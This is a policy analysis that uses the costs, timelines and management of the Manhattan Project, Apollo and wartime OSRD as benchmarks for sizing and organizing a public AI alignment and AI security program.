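# Apollo, Manhattan and DARPA as benchmarks for a public AI safety program

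## How to compare research programs from different decades

The American Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and ran from 1942 to 1946. The Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research and still operates. People who want governments to spend heavily on AI safety often ask for a "Manhattan Project", an "Apollo program" or a "DARPA" for the problem.

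The size of a past research program depends heavily on the method of comparison. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years in 2008 dollars. At its peak, it absorbed a share of national output that would equal about $132 billion in a single year in the US economy of late 2026. Both numbers are defensible, but the first measures total spending adjusted for inflation, while the second measures peak annual spending relative to the economy.

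### Terms

A *mission* is a government program with a stated technical goal, a deadline or other source of urgency, and its own budget and management. Manhattan and Apollo fit this definition closely, while DARPA fits it loosely because it is a standing agency that runs many programs at once. A *mission-scale* program has an annual budget comparable to that of one of these three. The term means little unless the speaker specifies which of the three they are comparing it to and on which measure.

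*AI safety* is work to prevent severe harm from AI systems. It covers alignment research and AI security. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. *AI security* means protecting AI models, data centers and critical software from theft, sabotage and attack, including attack by AI systems. Some security work is research, but much of it is engineering and construction, so a historical program could be a good example for security but a poor one for alignment. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

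The phrase "AI Manhattan Project" already refers to a program to build more powerful AI sooner. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the Manhattan model to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses the phrase to mean a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' computing resources, and that invests a similar share of the economy to the Manhattan or Apollo program at its peak. A safety program of the same size would have a different goal and might buy very different things.

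### Four measures

A dollar bought far more in 1944 than in 2026, and it was also a larger share of a much smaller economy. Four measures deal with these two facts in different ways.

The *inflation-adjusted total* restates each year's spending in the prices of one base year and adds up the results:

> adjusted total = sum over all program years of (spending in that year × price index in the base year ÷ price index in that year)

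A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services over time. Adjusting a program's spending with a price index gives roughly what the same purchases, such as engineering hours and tons of steel, would cost in the base year. It does not give the cost of achieving the same result, because methods improve. In guidance on its own index, NASA (2022) warns that inflation factors leave out productivity gains, and mentions computers as a classic case.

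The *annual average* spreads that total over the life of the program:

> annual average = adjusted total ÷ number of program years

A program's average annual cost is the natural figure to compare with an agency's yearly budget, but it depends on which years are counted and what the total includes. The Planetary Society, an American space-advocacy group, put Apollo's average at $24 billion a year for 1961 to 1972, in 2019 dollars. Yet its total for Apollo in those dollars was $264 billion, or $22 billion a year over 12 years and $19 billion a year over the program's full 14. The $24 billion seems to come from the group's $288 billion total for the wider lunar effort, which also includes the Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes.

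The other two measures need no price index, because both halves of the fraction are in the dollars of the same year:

> peak-year share of GDP = spending in the most expensive year ÷ GDP in that year

> peak-year share of federal outlays = spending in the most expensive year ÷ all federal spending in that year

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. A program's share of GDP at its peak measures how much of the country's output went to it, and its share of government spending measures its place among everything else the government was paying for. Both shares measure commitment, but they don't estimate what the work would cost today.

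Economic historians also recommend using different measures for different questions. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, prefer the GDP price index to consumer prices for valuing a past government project, and use the share of GDP to measure its importance to society as a whole. The choice can make a large difference. In *Defining Measures of Worth*, Williamson and Cain convert an accountant's 1931 salary of $2,250 to 2021 dollars and get $40,000 using consumer prices, but more than $668,000 using the share of GDP. They argue for reporting more than one measure, which is sound advice for research programs too.

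### Why Apollo cost $98 billion, or $309 billion

Two widely quoted totals for Apollo's cost differ by a factor of more than three. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which Deborah Stine wrote in 2009, converts $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time to $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts $25.8 billion to $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Both cover fiscal years 1960 to 1973. The totals differ because they use different scopes, base years and price indexes.

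The first step is to check which costs each program's total includes, because this changes the raw dollars. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), Casey Dreier rebuilt the Apollo accounts for The Planetary Society from NASA's yearly budget submissions. He found $20.6 billion of direct costs, mostly for rockets and spacecraft, and another $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries, the tracking network and other overhead. The $19.4 billion figure leaves out all of the overhead and some of the direct spending. The table behind it shows nothing for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. It also includes tests from a 1962 budget request that NASA apparently never paid for.

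Dreier's count also involves judgment calls, such as including early Saturn development that predates Apollo. But his total of $25.8 billion is within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973, a figure the Congressional Research Service mentions in a footnote but sets aside for lack of detail. Dreier's total is the better number on scope because it includes the space centers and their staff, without which nobody would have reached the Moon.

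The same spending comes to a larger total with a 2025 base year than with a 2008 one, because a 2025 dollar buys less. The Planetary Society's figures show the effect with scope held constant. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* gives the same $25.8 billion as $264 billion in 2019 dollars, and a later data sheet, Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960*, gives it as $298 billion in 2024 dollars. In 2025 dollars it is $309 billion.

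The choice of price index also affects the total. The Congressional Research Service used the price index for GDP, which covers everything the economy produces. Dreier used NASA's New Start Index, which the agency built to resemble its own purchases. Labor makes up 83% of that index, materials 12% and other factors 5%, and most of the labor portion follows the pay of professional, scientific and technical workers. Over decades, pay tends to rise faster than general prices, so an index weighted this heavily toward labor produces a larger total. The White House budget office recommends the GDP deflator, which is closely related to the GDP price index, as a general inflation assumption. NASA acknowledges this but prefers its own index for new missions.

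One can put rough sizes on the three effects. Consumer prices, on the index that US Inflation Calculator tables back to 1913, rose by about half between 2008 and 2025. With that as the base-year step, the bridge from one total to the other looks like this:

| Step | Multiplier | Apollo total after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service figure | | $98 billion (2008 dollars) |
| Scope: $19.4 billion becomes $25.8 billion | 1.33 | $130 billion (2008 dollars) |
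| Base year: 2008 becomes 2025 | about 1.5 | about $195 billion (2025 dollars) |
| Price index: general prices become NASA's index | about 1.6 | $309 billion (2025 dollars) |

The last multiplier is what remains after the others, so it also includes rounding and small differences in method. Still, it is clear enough that the choice of index accounts for the largest part of the gap, and it is the part reasonable people can disagree about. Specialists' pay would be a major cost of an alignment program, which is some reason to prefer the labor-heavy index when estimating its budget. But neither index tracks the pay of AI researchers, and Dreier himself treats every inflation adjustment as a guideline.

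### Shares of the economy and of the budget

The Congressional Research Service made its comparison because some policymakers wanted a Manhattan-style program for energy. It set the two historical programs beside federal energy technology research after the oil embargo of 1973 (and also compared them by threat, goal and customer). Its figures are these, with the dollar amounts in 2008 dollars:

| Program | Total | Fiscal years | Annual average | Peak-year share of GDP | Peak-year share of federal outlays |
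|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Energy research has the largest total of the three but by far the smallest peak share of GDP, because its total built up over 35 years of moderate budgets. Annual averages can also mislead. In its best-funded years, 1975 to 1980, energy research averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo by this count, but its peak share of GDP was a quarter of Apollo's. The economy had grown in the meantime, and Apollo's spending was less evenly spread. In fiscal year 1966 it reached $3.0 billion in the dollars of the time, more than twice its yearly average.

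Manhattan and Apollo tie on GDP but not on outlays, and the reason is the size of the government around them. If 0.4% of GDP was also 1% of federal outlays, then outlays were around 40% of GDP. The same sum for Apollo gives about 18%. Manhattan was a small part of an enormous war budget. Apollo took a bigger slice of a peacetime one. (Outlays of 40% of GDP are a wartime level, which sits oddly with the Congressional Research Service's dating of Manhattan's peak to 1946.)

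At current GDP, 0.4% would be $132 billion a year. This uses the $33.010 trillion annual rate that the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026) lists for the third quarter of 2026, from the official advance estimate of October 29. In November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of real growth for the quarter from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). A revision of that size adds roughly 0.2% to the level of GDP, too little to change the rounded $132 billion. Rounding in the 0.4% matters much more, because a true share from 0.35% to 0.45%, or about $116 billion to $149 billion, would appear as 0.4% in the table.

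Berg and Ho put 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion in mid-2025, when the economy was smaller. They also give a peak of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion, for the Apollo years. That is double the Congressional Research Service's share because it covers all of NASA, while the 0.4% covers Apollo alone.

### Comparisons to avoid

The most common error is comparing a program's total spending with someone else's spending in a single year. Apollo spent $309 billion over 14 years. *The Space Advocate* (2026), a Planetary Society newsletter, puts Apollo's peak spending at over $40 billion a year, which is the figure to compare with a technology company's annual spending or an annual government budget.

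The reverse error is to treat peak spending as the normal level. Dreier puts Apollo's cost, in the dollars of the time, at $57 million in fiscal year 1960, $3.4 billion in 1967 and $180 million in 1973. Spending 0.4% of GDP every year for a decade would therefore match Apollo's peak year but be a much larger undertaking overall. DARPA is a permanent agency whose spending doesn't rise and fall this way, so its annual budget is the useful figure.

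Budget documents also mix different measures of spending. Congress appropriates funds, an agency obligates them by signing contracts, and the cash goes out later. In a fast-growing program, the three amounts can differ a good deal within one year. The table behind the $19.4 billion figure is labeled "appropriations", but Dreier found that it combines requests for some years with obligations for others.

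Comparisons should also separate construction from research. Manhattan had to build uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, before it could make a bomb. Facilities construction took more than a quarter of all Apollo spending in fiscal years 1962 and 1963, and nothing from 1969 on. Much of what NASA booked as research and development was spent on building rockets and spacecraft. Frontier AI companies likewise put very large sums into capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centers and chips. A grant that pays ten alignment researchers for a year should be compared with a company's research payroll and the computing time its researchers use, while the cost of hardening a data center against intruders should be compared with the cost of building one.

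## The Manhattan Project: cost and organization

Most people associate the Manhattan Project with physicists, but most of its money went into factories. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1942 nobody had a proven way to make it in quantity. Brookings, a Washington think tank, breaks down the project's spending to the end of 1945, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that later took over the work:

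| Site or item | Cost (millions, dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (all facilities) | $1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | $512 | 27% |
| – Y-12 electromagnetic plant | $478 | 25% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | $156 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | $27 | 1% |
| – S-50 thermal diffusion plant | $16 | 1% |
| Hanford, Washington | $390 | 21% |
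| Raw and special materials | $103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | $74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 | 100% |

K-25, Y-12 and S-50 enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and Los Alamos designed the bombs. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) divides the project's spending into "plant" and "operations" and puts 73% under plant. Wellerstein's source doesn't define the terms, but he takes plant to mean construction and other one-off costs. Plant also includes 91% of research and development spending, so the category doesn't fit that definition exactly, but research and development was too small a share of the total to change the overall split much.

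The $1.9 billion total covers spending only through December 1945, so it is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's figure of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Statista, a data service, gives $2.19 billion from August 1942 to the end of 1946, which leaves about $300 million for 1946. Statista's monthly figures peak in mid-1944, and Brookings also names 1944 as the most expensive year, so the Congressional Research Service is probably wrong that spending peaked in 1946.

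Adjusting the Congressional Research Service's $22 billion for consumer price inflation gives about $33 billion in 2025 dollars. As with Apollo, an index based on pay gives a higher figure. Wellerstein used one for production workers and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars, even though he started from the lower total. The Veterans Breakfast Club, an American veterans' group, puts the cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion.

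### What the research cost

Los Alamos and the separate research and development budget line together cost $144 million, or 7.6% of the project's spending to the end of 1945. That is about $2.2 billion in today's money using the Congressional Research Service's conversion rate, extended to 2025, or $3.6 billion using the top of the Veterans Breakfast Club's range, 25 of today's dollars for each wartime dollar. The average for 1942 to 1945 is between $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion a year.

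This smaller figure is probably the fairer benchmark for alignment research. An alignment program would mostly pay for researchers and computing time, and private companies have already built the data centers. A program to protect those data centers would involve much more construction, so the full $33 billion or more is a better comparison for AI security.

The $144 million undercounts the research, though. It leaves out Clinton Laboratories, which did research as well as running a pilot plutonium reactor at Oak Ridge. Including it raises the share to 9%. The budgets for the big plants probably also contained engineering research that the table doesn't list separately.

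The researchers also depended on the factories. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Many alignment researchers similarly need access to frontier models. If companies refused that access and a government had to train its own models, a benchmark based on research costs alone would be far too low.

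### From scientific committees to the Army

The work began with the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which President Roosevelt set up in 1939 after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned him that an atomic bomb might be possible. In June 1940 the committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a new body of civilian scientists under Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the NDRC's leaders disagreed over whether fission had any military use. They asked an independent panel of physicists, who recommended a much stronger effort. Even then, the program cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

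In October 1941, Bush took encouraging British findings to Roosevelt. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told him to find out whether the country could build a bomb and at what cost, but to get further permission before starting production. Two months later the United States was at war. Bush took the uranium work out of the NDRC. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, five men then set broad policy: Bush, Harvard president James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall. Below this group, according to Atomic Archive, Bush put a senior scientist in charge of each line of research and a chemical engineer from Standard Oil in charge of pilot plants.

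The Army became involved because production would require enormous construction projects, which the Corps of Engineers knew how to run. It was also chosen for secrecy, which the program's leaders thought it was best prepared to enforce in wartime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The handover took more than a year. Army officers joined the planning meetings in March 1942 and started work on the plants while civilian scientists continued the research. The research contracts passed to the Army on May 1, 1943.

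On September 17, 1942, the Army put the project under a single manager, Leslie Groves, a colonel in the Corps of Engineers who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. According to Atomic Archive, within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a higher priority rating, which gave the project a stronger claim on scarce wartime supplies. Seidel writes in *Groves takes command* that Groves got the top rating by bluffing the official responsible. Groves also persuaded his superiors to set up a small Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project for the War and Navy departments and the civilian scientists. This gave him a largely free hand with the rest of the War Department.

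In many ways Groves's organization, the Manhattan Engineer District, worked like a large construction company. It bought land, signed contracts, ordered materials and housed a workforce that peaked at about 125,000. Gross and Sampat describe how he turned the research groups he inherited toward engineering and production, and hired industrial companies to run the production sites. Private firms also built and managed the workers' towns, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

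Very few of these workers knew what they were making, though several leading scientists knew the whole plan. The encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project* describes how the project split its laboratories into teams working on separate parts of the problem, while security staff monitored communications between them. Similar compartmentalization would suit some AI security work, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would do more harm to alignment research, where scientists need to check and build on each other's results.

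### Building plants before the science was ready

The project traded money for time by building factories for unproven processes. Uranium-235, the kind of uranium that works in a bomb, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and ordinary chemistry can't separate it from the rest. By May 1942 the scientists had three candidate methods for separating it: centrifuges, diffusion of a uranium gas through barriers, and electromagnets. They also had two designs for a reactor, then called a pile, that would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. One design used graphite to slow down the neutrons, and the other used heavy water.

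None of the five methods of producing fissile material was clearly ahead, so the leaders of the research proposed building pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them. Normally they would have kept experimenting until one method won, then built a pilot plant, and then a factory. Bush and Conant sent the proposal to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army do the construction. They worried that Germany was working on a bomb too, and that even a short delay could be catastrophic.

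On December 2, 1942, scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. It confirmed the physics, but Gross and Sampat note that the experimental pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Groves and the scientists still recommended skipping the pilot stage for the pile in their report to Roosevelt that month, and on December 28 he approved full-scale plants for plutonium and gaseous diffusion. The project did eventually build a pilot plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, but broke ground on the full-scale complex at Hanford just six months later.

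Some of the parallel work turned out to be unnecessary. The project had dropped centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and the heavy water pile soon afterwards. It still built heavy water plants in case graphite failed, but never used their product on a large scale during the war. Those plants cost $27 million, little more than 1% of the budget. The main production plants, K-25, Y-12 and Hanford, together cost $1.38 billion, or 73% of all spending to the end of 1945.

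Building early also risked producing fuel that wouldn't work in a bomb, and parallel fuel plants couldn't remove that risk. In 1944, the scientists found that the simple bomb design they had planned, which fires one piece of material into another like a gun, wouldn't work with plutonium. Los Alamos had to turn to implosion, a far more complicated method that compresses the plutonium with explosives. Without it, Hanford's plutonium would have been unusable in a bomb. The laboratory was unsure enough about implosion to test it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

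The case for taking these risks rested on a German threat that was much weaker than it seemed. Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*, and Wellerstein argues that Germany never came close to the industrial stage. Groves and his colleagues couldn't have known this in 1942. But a crash program spends extra money to save time, so anyone proposing one for AI safety has to show that time is short.

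### Overruns and a Congress in the dark

The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was $2.2 billion, nearly 15 times as much, partly because that figure runs to 1946. But later estimates were also far too low. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Bush guessed $400 million when he won Roosevelt's approval for an expanded effort. The final cost was about five times that.

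The administration could absorb these overruns partly because almost nobody in Congress knew about them. At first, officials paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other military purposes. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how Stimson and Bush asked congressional leaders in 1944 to provide $800 million, hide it, and discourage questions about it. The leaders put the money into a military spending bill under the phrase "expediting production". The request equaled more than 40% of the project's spending to the end of 1945, and only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for.

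Edmondson read the records of the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about it. A few members of Congress did become suspicious of the project. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating government waste, dropped his inquiry after Stimson asked him to. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who paid for his own inspection trips to military sites, asked several times to visit Oak Ridge before the administration agreed. Groves later wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, although Edmondson warns against taking all of Groves's claims at face value.

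A public alignment program couldn't rely on this kind of protection. It would fund universities and publish results, so its managers would have to justify any overrun openly, and a fifteenfold overrun would probably end the program. Some AI security work could be classified. Edmondson points out that Congress still funds certain CIA activities without listing them in the budget, though some legislators know about them.

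### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in June 1941, with Bush in charge. It absorbed the NDRC, added medical research, and worked on dozens of wartime problems at once, including radar, rockets, penicillin and malaria. Gross and Sampat put its total spending at $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. That is nearly four times what the Manhattan Project spent on Los Alamos and its separate research budget line combined. OSRD had only about 1,500 staff at its peak, because it paid universities and companies to do the research.

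OSRD prioritized speed when awarding contracts. In the NDRC's part of the agency, specialists drafted each proposal with a plan, a cost and a list of possible contractors. A committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. Work usually started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. They stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers.

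OSRD also had to persuade companies to take part. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions, and several firms refused to sign. The NDRC then let most companies patent their own inventions, as long as the government could use them for defense without paying royalties. It kept the stricter terms for laboratories it had largely built and equipped. A public program that hired frontier AI companies would face a similar negotiation, because the companies would be using know-how they had developed at their own expense.

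OSRD didn't run every program in the same way. Radar researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology improved one technology step by step. For penicillin, OSRD supported both growing the drug from mold and synthesizing it at the same time. Growing it from mold worked, but the synthetic program did not succeed during the war. It may have done some harm, because companies hesitated to build plants for natural penicillin that a synthetic version could make obsolete. In the malaria program, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds and found an important new drug, chloroquine, but too late for the war. The troops used atabrine, an existing drug, instead.

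Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is in some cases a better model for crisis research than the Manhattan Project. The bomb project had one goal and one customer, while many crises pose many kinds of problems for many users. For example, they think the US government focused too narrowly on vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic and could have used an agency like OSRD to also coordinate research on treatments, testing and public health measures. By the same reasoning, OSRD is the closer match for alignment, which involves many open research problems and has no single device to deliver.

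The comparison with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) has limits. Its director, Vannevar Bush, had direct access to the president and an almost unlimited budget, and the war gave scientists a strong reason to join. Much of the evidence also comes from people who worked at OSRD and had their own views about science policy to promote. MIT and the California Institute of Technology received about 40% of the spending, so it was more concentrated than the range of topics suggests.

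OSRD's most serious limit as a model for alignment is that it mainly applied existing science. Conant believed basic research should be done before a crisis. If alignment still lacks basic scientific understanding, quick contracts for applied work may not produce it.

Fission was a partial exception, because OSRD paid for basic research on it while the outcome was still uncertain. Its more than 100 fission contracts totaled $19 million, about 1% of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants only after about two years of this work. A public alignment program could likewise start with a broad set of research contracts and make a much larger commitment only if one approach proved strong enough to justify it.

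## The Apollo program: cost and organization

Congress funded Apollo openly. President Kennedy announced the goal, the deadline and a first estimate of the cost in a speech, and NASA had to defend its budget every year after that. That makes Apollo a more realistic political precedent for a public alignment program than the secret Manhattan Project.

The two programs also bought different things. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants, while rockets and spacecraft took about two-thirds of Apollo's, according to The Planetary Society:

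| Component | Dollars of the time | 2025 dollars | Share of total (dollars of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicles | $9.4 billion | $118 billion | 36% |
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | $99 billion | 31% |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | $60.5 billion | 20% |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | $32 billion | 12% |
| Total | $25.8 billion | $309 billion | 100% |

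The most expensive single item was the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the lunar missions, at $80 billion in 2025 dollars. The command and service module, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, cost $47 billion. The lunar module, which took two of them down to the surface, cost $28 billion. Construction of ground facilities was only 7% of the total in Dreier's accounts. Because Apollo spent so much on hardware, its total is as poor a guide to the cost of alignment research as the Manhattan Project's. The timing of the spending and the way NASA managed it are more useful.

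### Spending before the landing

Dreier's yearly figures, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation, show how fast the program grew. The totals also include staff, overhead and the tracking network.

| Fiscal year | Total | Launch vehicles | Spacecraft | Development and operations | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 299 | 175 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| 1962 | 881 | 386 | 83 | 28 | 252 |
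| 1963 | 2,001 | 758 | 364 | 136 | 561 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 1,263 | 877 | 140 | 638 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 1,434 | 1,010 | 171 | 215 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 1,543 | 1,201 | 197 | 29 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 1,374 | 1,275 | 274 | 45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 976 | 1,035 | 546 | 21 |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 578 | 913 | 534 | 0 |

Spending rose more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1966 at roughly $42 billion (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*), although 1967 was about 1% higher in the dollars of the time. Fiscal years then ended in June, so spending peaked about three years before the first landing in July 1969. By June 1968, before any Apollo crew had flown, NASA had committed three-quarters of the money it would spend on Apollo.

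A new vehicle costs the most while engineers are still designing, testing and fixing it. Building and flying more copies of a working design is cheaper. Spending on the parts of Apollo peaked roughly in the order NASA needed them: construction in 1964, rockets in 1966, spacecraft in 1967, and development and operations in 1968.

Early money let NASA work on all of these at once. It also paid for 21 robotic missions, launched over seven years for about $12 billion in today's money, partly to find out what the Moon's surface was like. The astronomer Thomas Gold had suggested that dust several meters deep might cover the smooth parts, in which case a lander could sink or topple over. For alignment, the closest equivalents to this early spending would probably be computing capacity, test environments and training for new researchers. But an alignment program's spending might not fall later as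 Apollo's did, because each new generation of AI models could bring new problems.

### The decision of April and May 1961

NASA had been studying a Moon landing since 1959, but neither Eisenhower nor, at first, Kennedy would pay for one. In December 1960, Eisenhower's advisers estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the earlier stages of the program (Logsdon, *Project Apollo*). Eisenhower thought this was far too much. In March 1961, Kennedy added $114 million for rockets but declined to fund the Apollo spacecraft.

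A NASA working group had already concluded in February that a safe Moon landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen between 1968 and 1971. A panel of alignment researchers probably would not sign a similar statement about their own field today.

Two events in April changed the politics. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Five days later, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and were quickly defeated. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), dated April 20, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether any other space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

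The clearest answer came from Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who ran NASA's rocket center in Huntsville, Alabama. His letter to Johnson, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), compared the possible goals. The United States would probably lose a race to launch a crewed laboratory, because the Soviets already had a rocket that could do it. It had a "sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon. Landing a crew and bringing it back was the hardest goal, and would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' best. Von Braun thought neither country had one, so the Soviet lead mattered least there and the United States had an "excellent chance" of winning.

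Johnson was more cautious, telling Kennedy in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) that the country "could conceivably be first" by 1966 or 1967. On May 8 NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended a moon landing before the end of the decade. They justified the expense mainly on grounds of national prestige. NASA's first target had been 1967, but according to *The NASA Position*, a short account of the agency's part in the decision, Webb suggested the later deadline to allow two more years for solving problems.

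On May 25 Kennedy put the plan to Congress in his *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961). He asked members to accept in advance a cost of $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five. He told them it would be better not to go at all than to go only halfway. Congress quickly added $549 million to NASA's budget with little opposition. Together with the March increase, this raised the budget by 89% in a year. The commitment was political, though, and Congress still voted on the money every year.

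Kennedy's estimate also turned out to be low. Apollo alone cost $15.1 billion in the five fiscal years from 1963 to 1967. The comparison is rough, because his figure was for spending on top of existing plans and also covered other space projects. But NASA had given Johnson a much larger estimate in April, $33.7 billion for its whole program through 1970, and Kennedy's speech asked for a commitment in advance while giving only the five-year cost.

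Kennedy's advisers could choose a goal that suited American strengths. A government starting an alignment program would have less choice, because the way AI develops would largely determine which problems the program had to solve.

### A strong headquarters and hundreds of contractors

NASA split the technical work among its field centers. Huntsville developed the rockets, a new center in Houston handled the spacecraft and trained the astronauts, and another new center in Florida ran the launches. Politics influenced where the work went. NASA surveyed 23 sites for the spacecraft center before choosing Houston, whose representative in Congress, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget. Logsdon thinks NASA would have found it difficult to choose anywhere else.

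NASA coordinated its centers through a program office at its Washington headquarters. According to *The Program Management Concept*, a chapter on how NASA ran Apollo, Samuel Phillips gave this office authority over design, procurement, testing, manufacturing and operations. Phillips was an Air Force general who had led the development of the Minuteman missile. He also wanted more people from outside NASA's culture. In 1964 he listed 55 positions for Air Force officers, many in project control, according to DVIDS, a US military news service.

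Phillips's main tool was configuration management. The program office kept an official record of the design, and engineers needed approval to change it. Without this control, one contractor could improve a part and discover months later that it no longer fit a part made by another. Phillips expected NASA's engineers to resist the method because it took away some of their freedom.

More than 500 contractors did most of the building for Apollo, and a different company made each of the Saturn V's three stages. NASA's own staff mostly planned and checked the work, but they could only check it if they understood it as well as the contractors did. At one point von Braun's engineers were taking apart each Saturn V second stage that North American Aviation delivered, which nearly stopped production. Webb told them to trust American industry. At a meeting to settle the dispute, one of the engineers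 held up a rag and said they were finding things like it inside. They compromised on a rule that NASA would spend 10% of its funding on in-house expertise and checks on contractors. A government that paid frontier AI companies to do safety work would need a similar rule, because otherwise it would depend on the companies' own accounts of their results.

NASA also saved time through "all-up" testing. It launched the complete Saturn V with every stage live on the rocket's first flight, in November 1967, instead of testing one stage at a time. The flight succeeded. A failure could have destroyed the whole vehicle and left engineers unsure of the cause, so the method depended on thorough ground tests. University of Wisconsin lecture slides on Apollo's management list rigorous component testing alongside all-up flights.

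Managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Kennedy had fixed the schedule and promised to bring the crew home safely, so cost had to rise. NASA sometimes compromised on science too, changing later robotic missions to collect the engineering data Apollo needed, which some scientists resented for years. That was tolerable because Apollo's main product was a landing. An alignment program's product would be research, so a headquarters that often overruled its scientists to stay on schedule could end up with little useful work.

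### Choosing a route to the Moon

When Kennedy gave his speech, NASA hadn't decided how to reach the Moon. It had three main options:

- *Direct ascent*: an enormous new rocket, called Nova, would send one complete spacecraft to the surface.
- *Earth orbit rendezvous*: two or more smaller rockets would launch separately and meet in Earth orbit before the trip.
- *Lunar orbit rendezvous*: the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up to meet it.

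In mid-1961, one of three study groups considered only direct ascent, and the other two favored meeting in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center in Virginia, thought they were overlooking the best option, a lander that would leave the heavy return ship in lunar orbit and therefore need far less fuel. In November he bypassed several managers and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager. Management's first reaction was to discipline him, but George Low, a senior official in the human spaceflight office, thought most of the argument was sound.

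Headquarters then ran its own comparison. Joseph Shea, who ran systems engineering there, worried that Huntsville would oppose lunar orbit rendezvous because it had never studied it. Houston came to support the idea in early 1962, after its designers found how hard it would be to build one spacecraft that could both land on the Moon and re-enter the Earth's atmosphere. In June von Braun surprised his staff by endorsing it too. With two specialized spacecraft, a single Saturn V could launch the whole mission.

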